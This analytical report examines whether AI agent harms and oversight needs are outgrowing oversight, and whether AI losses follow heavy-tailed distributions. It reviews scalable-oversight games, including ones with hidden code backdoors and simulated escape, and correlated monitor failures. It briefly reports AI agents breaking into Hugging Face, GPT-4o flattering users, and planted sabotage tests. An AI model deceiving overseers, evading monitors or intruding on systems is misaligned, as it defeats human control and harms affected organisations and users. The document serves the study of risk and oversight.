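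### How to tell whether harm is growing

A rising number of incidents wouldn't prove that agents are becoming more dangerous. If agents do eleven times as much work, with the same incident rate and the same distribution of losses per incident, they will cause about eleven times as many incidents. The worst incident will probably also be larger because there are more of them. It would be about 3.3 times as large at a tail index of 2 and about nine times as large at 1.1.

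A rise in the average loss per incident would be better evidence, provided researchers counted only incidents above a fixed size. Otherwise a change in how often companies report minor incidents could alter the average. Researchers would also need to know how many hours the agents worked, what permissions they had and whether anyone could repair the damage. Insurers' claims records could supply some of the loss data.

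An experiment could separate the effect of autonomy from that of ability. Researchers could put the same model in charge of a simulated company and let it take 10, 100 or 1,000 steps between human checks, with narrow permissions in some runs and wide ones in others. They could compare the average loss in the worst 1% of runs (the expected shortfall). If it rose much faster than the average loss across all runs as checks became rarer, autonomy would be widening the range of outcomes and not just adding errors. If it levelled off wherever permissions were narrow, companies could allow long runs if they kept permissions narrow. The researchers would need thousands of runs to measure the worst 1%, and they would have to simulate the customers, suppliers and other companies' agents through which real damage could spread.

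## Does oversight keep pace?

Fears about autonomy are partly about speed. If agents spread damage twice as fast, the tail index of that damage halves unless people also discover the damage twice as fast. Many people who worry about tail risk claim more broadly that the need for oversight is growing faster than oversight itself. There is little public data on either rate, and researchers don't yet agree on how to measure them.

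### Two ways to define the gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, examine what happens when companies use AI to do their own AI research. Oversight demand is how much oversight that work needs. Oversight capacity is how much a company could provide with its staff, expertise and monitoring tools, and oversight achieved is how much it does provide. The oversight gap is the difference between what the work needs and what it gets:

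oversight gap = oversight demand - oversight achieved

The formula leaves out capacity because companies can leave it unused. If a company skips its usual review to meet a launch date, the gap grows even though the number of reviewers stays the same.

Automation could widen or narrow the oversight gap. Agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can watch them continuously, which few employees would accept. AI tools could help people find mistakes, and researchers could use the time they save to check more work, though they could instead use it to make AI more capable. Agents may also make more errors than people do, produce more work per hour than anyone can read, and reach results that people struggle to understand. If companies employ fewer researchers, those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to spot its flaws.

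Sienicki and Sienicki compare capability with control instead. Their capability-control gap is:

G(t) = C_AI(t) - C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt it. They grant that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate the difference. The formula expresses the claim that capability is outgrowing control but is not evidence for it. METR's time horizons, which double every few months, measure only part of C_AI(t).

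The two gaps can move in opposite directions. If an agent starts doing five times as much work at a tenth of the error rate, it is more capable but leaves half as many errors to find. The capability-control gap widens unless control also improves. The demand for oversight may fall because there are fewer errors, or it may rise if the remaining errors are more serious.

Control can be adequate even while the gap widens. Suppose a company can oversee ten times as much work as it needs to. If its needs double every six months and its capacity doubles every year, its capacity will still meet its needs for about 3.3 years. A company that can oversee only half of what it should will remain at half if its needs and capacity grow at the same rate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a narrowing gap can be unsafe if it started out too wide.

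If a company changes its agents every month but needs three months to test each change, it will always be running agents that nobody has fully tested, unless its existing limits already cover the changes. The lag is partly a choice, because the company could wait for the tests before deploying each change. Control can weaken even when the model stays the same, for instance if a company connects it to a payment system that the tests didn't cover.

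### Ashby's law and its limits

An older argument from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, suggests that oversight is bound to struggle. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, summarises the law of requisite variety, proposed by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders. Under this law, a regulator can keep something within limits only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it must correct. A thermostat that controls only a heater, for example, can't cool a room in July. If 20 disturbances each need a different response, a regulator with five responses can deal with at most five of them.

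An agent chooses how to carry out a task, so it keeps creating situations that its overseers may not have planned for. A yearly audit is a single response to all of them. Janssen concludes that such an audit can't be the only check on a large group of agents, but calls this conclusion "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

Ashby's law concerns disturbances that need different responses, and nobody knows how to count those for an AI agent. Counting the agent's possible sequences of actions would greatly exaggerate their number. One response can also correct many faults, since an operator can switch off an agent without knowing which mistake it was making. And an overseer can reduce the variety of disturbances instead of matching it, for example by taking away the agent's access to email. Ashby's law is therefore a reason to distrust infrequent, fixed checks, but it doesn't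 show that people can't oversee capable agents.

### How much can twenty people check?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 60 consequential actions an hour, such as making a payment or changing a customer's record. Twenty reviewers who each check 30 actions an hour cover 600 of the 60,000 actions, or 1%. If the number of actions grows eightfold and the company hires no more reviewers, coverage falls to 0.125%. The company would need 160 reviewers to get back to 1%, and 16,000 to check everything.

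Growth on this scale is realistic. The running time of OpenAI's agents rose from about 4 hours a day per researcher to about 46. A researcher who checked agents for all of an eight-hour day could have spent two hours on each hour of agent work before the rise, and about ten minutes after it. Running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check, because agents spend some of it waiting for programs to finish.

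Reviewers can use a filter to choose which actions to check. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, and that the filter sends reviewers the 1% of actions it rates as riskiest. If that 1% includes 90% of the harmful actions, about 1 in 110 of the actions they review will be harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they picked at random.

| | Actions an hour | Harmful actions an hour | Share of harmful actions that reviewers see |
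|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 60,000 | 6 | 1% |
| With the filter | 60,000 | 6 | 90% |
| Random checks, eight times the work | 480,000 | 48 | 0.125% |
| With the filter, eight times the work | 480,000 | 48 | 11% |

In the last row, the filter still flags 1% of the actions, but that is now 4,800 an hour, and the reviewers have time for only an eighth of them. If they choose which flagged actions to review at random, they see about 11% of the harmful actions. They would see more if the filter also ranked the flagged actions by how likely they are to be harmful.

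The calculation changes if the filter tends to miss the same things as the agents. Suppose an agent repeats one kind of harmful action ten times. If the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each action, the chance that it misses all ten is 1 in 10 billion. But if the filter comes from the same model as the agents, and always misses a tenth of the kinds of harm they cause and catches the rest, the chance is 10%. The filter catches 90% of harmful actions on average in both cases, so a test that measured only the average would not reveal the difference.

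Adding a second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each filter misses a share m of harmful actions and c is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is:

m² + c × m(1 - m)

Two independent filters that each miss 10% of problems together miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%, and if they make identical mistakes, they still miss 10%. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly argues that institutional checks that used to be independent can weaken together if an AI system's abilities grow faster than people's tools for understanding it. For example, a regulator, a court and an outside auditor might all rely on the same inadequate explanation of what the system did.

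### What checking does to people

The example so far assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that approval is a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Even with the filter, only about one in 111 of the actions that reach the reviewers is harmful, so they spend nearly all their time approving harmless ones.

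Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, two of whom oppose fully autonomous agents, review research on automation in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking for permission, people develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also show automation bias, accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making up their own minds.

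Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet the cases left to them are often the hardest. A pilot may have to fly by hand for the first time in months when the autopilot fails in a storm.

Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people supervising AI agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that experienced programmers take shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Other evidence is less direct. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at several centres who had used AI during colonoscopies, and warn of a loss of skill. Their study was observational, so it is hard to rule out other changes at those centres as the cause. Kosmyna and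 colleagues found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help, but that doesn't show how well they would later catch an AI's mistakes.

Together these studies are good evidence of the effect's direction but poor evidence of its size. Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how many harmful actions tired reviewers approve. If reviewers in the example recognise 90% of the harmful actions that the filter sends them, the company stops 81% of all harmful actions. If fatigue lowers their success to 50%, the company stops 45%, and nearly three times as many get through.

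Reviewers' fatigue could also affect how agents learn. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, so if a tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation reads well, training may reward fluent explanations over sound plans. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possibility. If it happens, reviewers would see fewer obvious problems while the actual problems stayed the same or grew.

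They suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, check a finished batch of work instead of approving each step, and regularly do the underlying job without AI. Employers could rotate reviewers between tasks and make sure nobody approves work they stand to gain from. They could also plant errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but early evidence suggests that users like such systems less. Tracking how reviewers perform is also a form of workplace surveillance.

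Mitchell and colleagues question whether people can adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that its user has to follow as they happen. That makes oversight harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Their stronger argument is that people seldom study explanations of an agent's behaviour closely, and a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong action, so better explanations alone won't solve the problem.

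### Can weaker systems oversee stronger ones?

If people can't check enough of what AI systems do, other AI systems might check it for them. But at any given time, people have no equally capable system they already trust to check the most capable one. Researchers therefore study scalable oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this by having language models play four games. In each game, one side tried to maintain oversight and the other tried to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning depends only on d, the opponent's rating minus the overseer's:

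chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises steadily with general ability, and finally levels off. Whether oversight becomes easier or harder as models improve then depends on which side gains more from extra ability. In a debate, the judge's skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill hardly changed. In a game where one side hid flaws in computer code and the other looked for them, the side hiding them gained more.

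A company might also oversee a very capable system in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate how often this would succeed in each game, with the best number of steps for that game, if the final system were 400 points above the first trusted model in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success |
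|---|---|
| Debate: a judge decides which of two models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: players find out who among them has a hidden role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: a model looks for a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a model tries to stop a simulated escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so even the best of these results is barely above chance. The estimates are lower for more capable systems.

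Smaller steps don't always help. Suppose the overseer has an 800-point advantage when both sides are equally able, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill to either side. If the final system is 1,200 points more capable than the first trusted model, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, three steps 75% and seven steps 83%. Beyond seven, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. Without the overseer's advantage, a single step succeeds only about 0.1% of the time, and adding steps lowers that rate slightly. Designing tasks that favour the overseer therefore matters more than adding steps.

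Even a high success rate may not be enough if people have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if each new attempt has the same chance of failure and any failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially. If the chance of failure is 10% each time, the chance of keeping control drops below half after seven attempts, and if it is 1%, after 69 attempts.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to. The researchers also treated the steps as independent, although an error in one could carry over to the next. The overseers in the games had few of a company's powers, such as restricting what an agent can access. The overseers' success rates are evidence that supervision by a weaker model can fail badly when it depends mainly on outthinking a stronger one, but because of these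 limitations they don't estimate how often people would lose control of a real system.

### How oversight could keep up

People who are more optimistic don't expect reviewers to read everything. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy between compilers and AI tools that could let people supervise work too large to inspect directly. A compiler translates the readable language programmers write into the basic instructions a computer runs, so programmers seldom read those instructions. The analogy is limited because a compiler follows exact rules, while people often give agents vague instructions and have to judge whether the result is what they meant.

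AI reviewers also have an advantage over human ones, because a company that runs eight times as many agents can run eight times as many AI reviewers if it is willing to pay for them. The quality of their work is harder to guarantee. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in an office, which lost money. Anthropic tried again months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better. But when the same system ran a shop at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because Anthropic changed the models and the supervision together, the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. The later failure suggests that AI supervision that works in one office can fail in another, where people may try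 different tricks.

Limiting what agents can do requires less understanding of them than checking their reasoning does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, checks that require people to follow a system's reasoning weaken more than those that intervene from outside. A bank that refuses any payment over $500 doesn't need to know why an agent requested a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits of this kind when they argue that companies can control AI by ordinary means.

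Companies can also prioritize human review of actions that nobody can undo. If 1 in 200 of the 60,000 hourly actions is irreversible, the twenty reviewers can check all 300 before they happen and spend the other half of their time checking samples of the rest afterwards. Those later checks work only if somebody notices a mistake before it causes lasting harm. A company can restore a deleted file, for example, but can't undo a leak. If the work increased eightfold, though, there would be 2,400 irreversible actions an hour, and the reviewers could check only a quarter of them.

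Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards can sometimes make up for one another, so an agent with narrow permissions may need less monitoring. But if a company leaves one dangerous route open, better safeguards elsewhere won't close it. For example, an agent that can't make large payments might still change the bank details on a customer's account.

Companies also need a reason to use the oversight they can afford, and the law may not give them a suitable one. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach suits agents poorly, because developers intend agents to work largely without people, and that many agents may not count as high-risk anyway. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so evidence of how well the rules work will come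 late.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research and its oversight, and these five bear most directly on whether oversight keeps pace.

| Measure | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberate sabotage that a company catches in a test | Whether its oversight can work | It doesn't show how often AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
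| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Whether more review leads to fewer defects | Companies may define defects differently |
| Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Whether the need for oversight is rising | The best-hidden attempts never enter the count |
| List of actions that agents may take without approval | How much companies rely on agents | It shows what agents may do, not what they do |
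| Time that researchers spend on checking | How much oversight people provide | It doesn't show how closely they pay attention |

Tests with planted errors must be large to measure rare failures. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of error the testers thought to plant.

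Companies could estimate the number of undetected errors by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two reviewers check the same work separately. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first one's 20 errors, or 60%, which suggests that the 18 errors are about 60% of the total. That makes 30 errors in all, four of which both reviewers missed. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so two copies of one AI model would be a poor choice.

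Companies would also need better records. Janssen points out that an ordinary log can show that an agent had permission to take an action, but not whether a person had the authority and the time to stop it. It also can't show whether separate actions were connected. Suppose one agent reads confidential details of a merger and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both may have had permission, but the log won't show whether the message contained those details unless it also traces where the information went. Janssen has designed an experiment to compare how well experts answer such questions using ordinary records and more detailed ones, but has not yet reported results.

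Tracking these measures over several generations of models would provide the most useful evidence. Oversight would be keeping pace if companies caught the same share of planted sabotage as the saboteurs became more capable, serious defects didn't escape review more often, and discovery times fell at least as fast as agents sped up. Later discovery times can be compared with the week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Oversight would be falling behind if companies let agents take more irreversible actions without approval while catching a smaller share of sabotage.

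Companies hold most of this data and have reasons to keep it private, since it could reveal weaknesses or embarrass them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would keep each company's figures private, but they could hide failing oversight at an individual company.

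## Are losses from AI heavy-tailed?

Poor oversight gives errors more time to spread, but how bad the worst results are depends on the shape of the loss distribution. Nobody has recorded enough losses from AI incidents to find that shape directly by fitting a curve to the largest ones. Researchers rely instead on counts of incidents, mathematical models and the records of older hazards such as cyberattacks, wars and pandemics. These sources make a heavy tail plausible, especially for financial losses, but they don't measure it.

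### Incidents and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. No source covers all incidents or all use, so the paper builds an index of each. Each index is the average of several series, all scaled to equal 1 in 2023.

| Index | Series | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Cases in the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on the press; OpenAI's counts of reported and removed content; Anthropic's counts of banned accounts and reports to a child-protection centre; lawsuits over generative AI | 3.77 |
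| Usage | Monthly users of Google's Gemini; weekly users of ChatGPT; daily ChatGPT messages; amount of text that models process; companies' spending on access to models, which counts twice | 19.26 |

Incidents almost quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out each series in turn, then each pair of series. The rate fell in 44 of the 45 versions. When only one series was left out, it fell to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The exception used only the two companies' own incident figures, which have large gaps in 2023.

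Leaving out a series shows whether the result depends on one source, but not whether most of the sources share a bias. Journalists may report more incidents when AI is in the news and fewer as failures become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting is by far the larger effect in the AI Incident Database, so true incidents have probably grown faster than that series. Incidents per unit of use could have stayed constant only if the share of incidents that reach the index had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level.

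The companies' figures have a different bias, since they rise when a company looks harder for abuse, and they include harm that the company prevented. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's counts grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so counts per message fell by only about an eighth. The usage index may also overstate growth in use, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question. It is fairly clear that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but three yearly figures are weak evidence that AI has become five times safer to use.

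### Is the worst incident getting worse?

Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, so losses could grow even if there are fewer incidents per unit of use. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements by Google's AI search feature. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

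These cases were chosen because they are striking, so they don't measure the overall severity of AI incidents. The lawsuit figures are what plaintiffs claim, and settlements may be much smaller. The series also starts with generative AI, so it leaves out earlier harms such as the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. Even if the distribution of losses stayed the same, 3.77 times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about 1.9 times as large with a tail index of 2, or 3.3 times as large with a tail index of 1.1. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is far larger, but two hand-picked cases can't show how much the whole distribution has shifted.

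Incident databases don't yet provide the loss figures needed to estimate a tail index. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines the three main public databases into 1,901 incidents and labels each by type of risk, type of system, area of impact and the organisation responsible, but not by the size of the loss. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity from 0 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats those ratings as a ranking, in which a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. A tail index depends on the ratios between losses, so it can't be calculated from such ratings.

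News coverage is a poor measure of severity. *RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents, and the number of reports per incident is heavy-tailed. A few incidents account for a large share of the reports, so a measure based on coverage could show a heavy tail even if the harms did not.

### Correlated failure

Losses can be much larger if many AI systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, serve over 80% of deployments. A fault at any of them could reach thousands of businesses at once. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions.

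The 80% figure comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and covers only business customers. Its *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put the three companies' shares of the business market at 32%, 25% and 20% in mid-2025, or 77% together. TechBriefly (2025) notes that the survey covered 150 technical decision-makers and that Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the problem would remain unless the market were far less concentrated.

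Even a small correlation matters when there are many customers. Suppose n customers have equally variable losses, and the losses of any two have a correlation r. The variance of their average loss is the variance of one customer's loss multiplied by:

r + (1 - r)/n

If the average correlation between two customers' losses, r, is zero, the average loss across 10,000 customers is very predictable. If r is 0.01, that average is only as predictable as it would be for 99 independent customers, and adding more customers hardly helps. On Menlo's figures, two businesses chosen at random would share a main provider about 21% of the time. If faults at the provider caused 5% of the variation in each customer's losses, r would be 5% of 21%, or about 0.01.

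Trout and colleagues say the danger is limited because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops responding. It is less useful when the model keeps producing plausible but wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. It may not help at all against a weakness that all models share, such as vulnerability to hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack, but it has not yet caused a major loss.

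Trout and colleagues call these "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions", which is a slight overstatement. If every fault disabled all of one provider's customers and each lost a similar amount, there would be a few very large losses, all of roughly the same, predictable size. A power law requires faults of many sizes, from one that affects a single product to one that affects every provider, or damage that keeps spreading from company to company.

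### What four years without a catastrophe prove

In the about four years since the release of ChatGPT, AI hasn't caused a catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If every year has the same chance p of such an event and the years are independent, the chance of four years without one is (1 - p)^4. This stays above 5% until p reaches 53%, so at 95% confidence we can rule out only a yearly chance above 53%. Ten years without such an event would lower the limit to 26%, and thirty would lower it to about 10%.

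The 53% figure is a limit, not an estimate, so it doesn't imply that 53% is likely. Someone who first thought yearly chances of 10% and 0.1% equally plausible would give the 10% chance a weight of 40% after four years without an event, so the record favours the lower figure only slightly.

However, AI use rose quickly over those years, with Trout and colleagues' usage index growing more than fourfold a year on average. If the expected number of catastrophes also quadrupled each year, four years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a chance of up to 90% of one in the fourth year alone, because most of the risk would fall in that year and the earlier years would provide little evidence about it. Improving safeguards would push the expected number down, and a record without catastrophes can't show whether safeguards or growing use has had the larger effect.

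Smaller losses could be more informative, because a power law would relate their frequency to that of larger ones. Suppose 100 AI incidents a year each cost at least $1 million. The table shows how often an incident would cost more than $100 billion if a single power law covered the whole range.

| Tail index | Average time between losses above $100 billion | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|---|
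| 2 | 100 million years | Almost 100% |
| 1.1 | 3,200 years | 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 56 years | 93% |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 28% |

Four years without a $100 billion loss would be unsurprising in every row. We would therefore learn more about the tail from good data on the number and size of million-dollar incidents than from the absence of a catastrophe.

### Can a threshold create a heavy tail?

Many people fear that AI systems will seem safe until some change pushes them past a critical point. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this idea. A parameter x, such as the computing power used to train a system or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. The system causes no damage while x is below a critical value c. Above c, it jumps to a different state and causes damage that depends on the distance x - c. Whether the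 damage has a power-law tail depends on how it changes with that distance.

Suppose the damage is worst just above the critical value and equals (x - c)^(-k), where k is positive. It then exceeds y only if x lies above c by less than y^(-1/k). If x is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that narrow band, the chance is proportional to the width of the band:

chance that damage exceeds y ∝ y^(-1/k)

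This is a power law with a tail index of 1/k, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 0.5 if k is 2. It requires only that the parameter has some chance of landing very close to c, not that the parameter itself has a heavy tail.

Cascades are a realistic example. When each failure causes b more on average, a cascade has an average of 1/(1 - b) failures, so the danger in this case grows as b rises towards its critical value of 1. If b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 1% chance that the average exceeds 100 and a 0.1% chance that it exceeds 1,000. Not knowing how closely connected a network is can therefore produce a power law with an index of 1.

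Now suppose instead that damage starts near zero at a threshold c and grows as (x - c)^q, where q is positive. Damage exceeds y only if x is above c + y^(1/q), so extreme damage requires an extreme value of x. If x has an upper limit, so does the damage. If the tail of x is exponential, the probability of damage above y falls faster than any power law as y grows. Damage has a power-law tail only if x already has one, and the damage function then changes the index from a to a/q.

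Perrier mixes the two versions. The proof assumes that damage grows without limit as x nears c, but the tail formula and the paper's main example use a positive power of x - c. The claim that extreme damage is effectively as likely as crossing the threshold is wrong in both versions. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, c is 0.9, and the damage is 1/(x - c). The chance of crossing is 10%, but the chance of damage above 1,000 is only 0.1%, and larger amounts are even less likely.

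In both versions, damage of this kind can't be more likely than crossing the threshold, so keeping x below c prevents it. A threshold can also create a power law from an ordinary parameter, but only if damage becomes enormous near c (a sudden jump isn't enough), and only up to the real-world limit on damage. Perrier doesn't specify what x would be in a real AI system or test the model on data, so the paper shows how a heavy tail could arise but not that losses from AI have one.

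### Cyberattacks

Hazards with longer records than AI offer some evidence about how heavy a tail can be. Cyberattacks resemble many AI failures because damage spreads through software that companies share. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. They measured an event's size by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the number of claims each year. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted the sizes well, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

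They estimate that an event 100 times as large as MOVEit, the largest in their data, would happen once every 206 years on average and cost about $200 billion. They find this reassuring, since insurers have coped with natural disasters of that size. But the 206-year estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across random resamples of the data. At an index of 0.74, events in each tenfold range of sizes add 82% more to the average loss than events in the range below. Rare events would therefore account for most of the expected loss, unless something limits their size. Henderson and colleagues suggest that people's reactions might limit it. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies that had not yet been hit shut down their computers as the news spread.

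Financial losses seem to have an even heavier tail. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses a database of 132,126 cyber events and estimates a tail index below 0.5 for most types of event and most industries. Fewer than 3% of the events had usable data, and companies often don't disclose losses. If large losses are more likely to become public, the tail will look heavier than it is. Estimates differ even for famous cases. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed computers around the world, cost $1.7 billion according to the source that Henderson and colleagues use, and tens of billions in the United States alone according to Trout and colleagues.

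Records of cyber events are probably the best available guide to financial losses from AI agents, because agents use the same networks and depend on a few large suppliers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI failure was itself a cyberattack. But these records are a poor guide to deaths, and they mostly describe human attackers, who may be slower or more cautious than agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to price the risk from AI agents, uses cyber records to check that its range of losses is realistic, but not to estimate how often losses will occur.

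Banks' losses from fraud, mistakes and failed systems may be a better guide to losses from agents that do office work. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports estimates between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of banking. Six were below 1, but only two clearly so. An agent that takes over a bank clerk's work could also make a clerk's most expensive mistakes. It might make them less often than a clerk, or all of the bank's agents might make them at once.

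### Wars and pandemics

War deaths have a very heavy tail. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) finds tail indices between 0.54 and 0.64 in three data sets. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) examines 565 conflicts since AD 1 and accounts for the fact that deaths can't exceed the world's population. It estimates that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the record probably doesn't contain the worst wars that could happen. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that the long gaps between great wars can mislead people into thinking the risk has fallen.

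Wars are a reasonable comparison for dangers in which opponents keep responding to each other, such as an arms race between military AI systems, because a small clash can grow to almost any size. But wars usually grow over months or years because leaders keep choosing to fight, and they can also choose to stop. War death counts are therefore a poor guide to an accident that nobody wants to continue, and the counts for early wars are very rough.

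The evidence on pandemics is more disputed. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* uses 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and finds a tail so heavy that the average would be infinite without a limit on deaths. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fits a power law with index 0.34 to the epidemics in the same data that killed more than about 33,000 people, but a log-normal distribution fits almost equally well. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) concludes that the data don't favour a power law and that researchers need much better data. A log-normal distribution is still heavy-tailed, so the disagreement is about how heavy the tail is. The difference matters a great deal for the largest events, because a log-normal always has a finite average.

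Past pandemics are direct evidence about how many people a virus designed with AI might kill. They don't show how often such an attack would happen, and a designed virus could be worse than any natural one. Pandemics are a weaker guide to software that copies itself, because it can spread around the world in minutes and engineers can distribute a repair far faster than doctors can vaccinate a population.

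| Hazard | Measure of size | Tail index | How much rarer an event ten times as large is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber events with several victims | Organisations affected | 0.74 | 5.5 times | Henderson and colleagues |
| Cyber losses | Money | Below 0.5 for most types | Less than 3.2 times | Malavasi and colleagues |
| Banks' operational losses | Money | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5 to 16 times | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |
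| Wars | Deaths | 0.54 to 0.64 | 3.5 to 4.4 times | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* |
| Epidemics | Deaths | 0.34 | 2.2 times | *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* |

Nearly all these estimates are below 1, but people who study heavy tails tend to choose hazards that have them. A plane crash can kill only the people on board and some on the ground, and the crash of one self-driving car is similarly limited. But a faulty update to a million cars could crash many of them at once. The right comparison for AI therefore depends on whether its failures stay separate. Where agents share a provider or can pass damage on to each other, a heavy tail is the more reasonable assumption for financial losses. For mass deaths, there is no comparable record of smaller AI disasters to extrapolate from, so the case for a heavy tail depends on how closely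 a particular danger resembles a war or a pandemic.

### Data that would settle the question

To estimate the tail index, researchers would need to know the loss, in money or deaths, from every AI incident above a fixed size. About fifty such losses would usually be enough to tell an index of 1.1 from one of 2, since the standard errors would be about 0.16 and 0.28 respectively. Telling a power law from a log-normal would take many more. Henderson and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two with over 150 events.

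Researchers would also need to know which losses had the same cause. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would record each incident's model, version, estimated loss and root cause. With those details, researchers could count how many organisations each fault affected and see whether backups had contained it. Trout and colleagues expect governments will have to require companies to disclose some of this.

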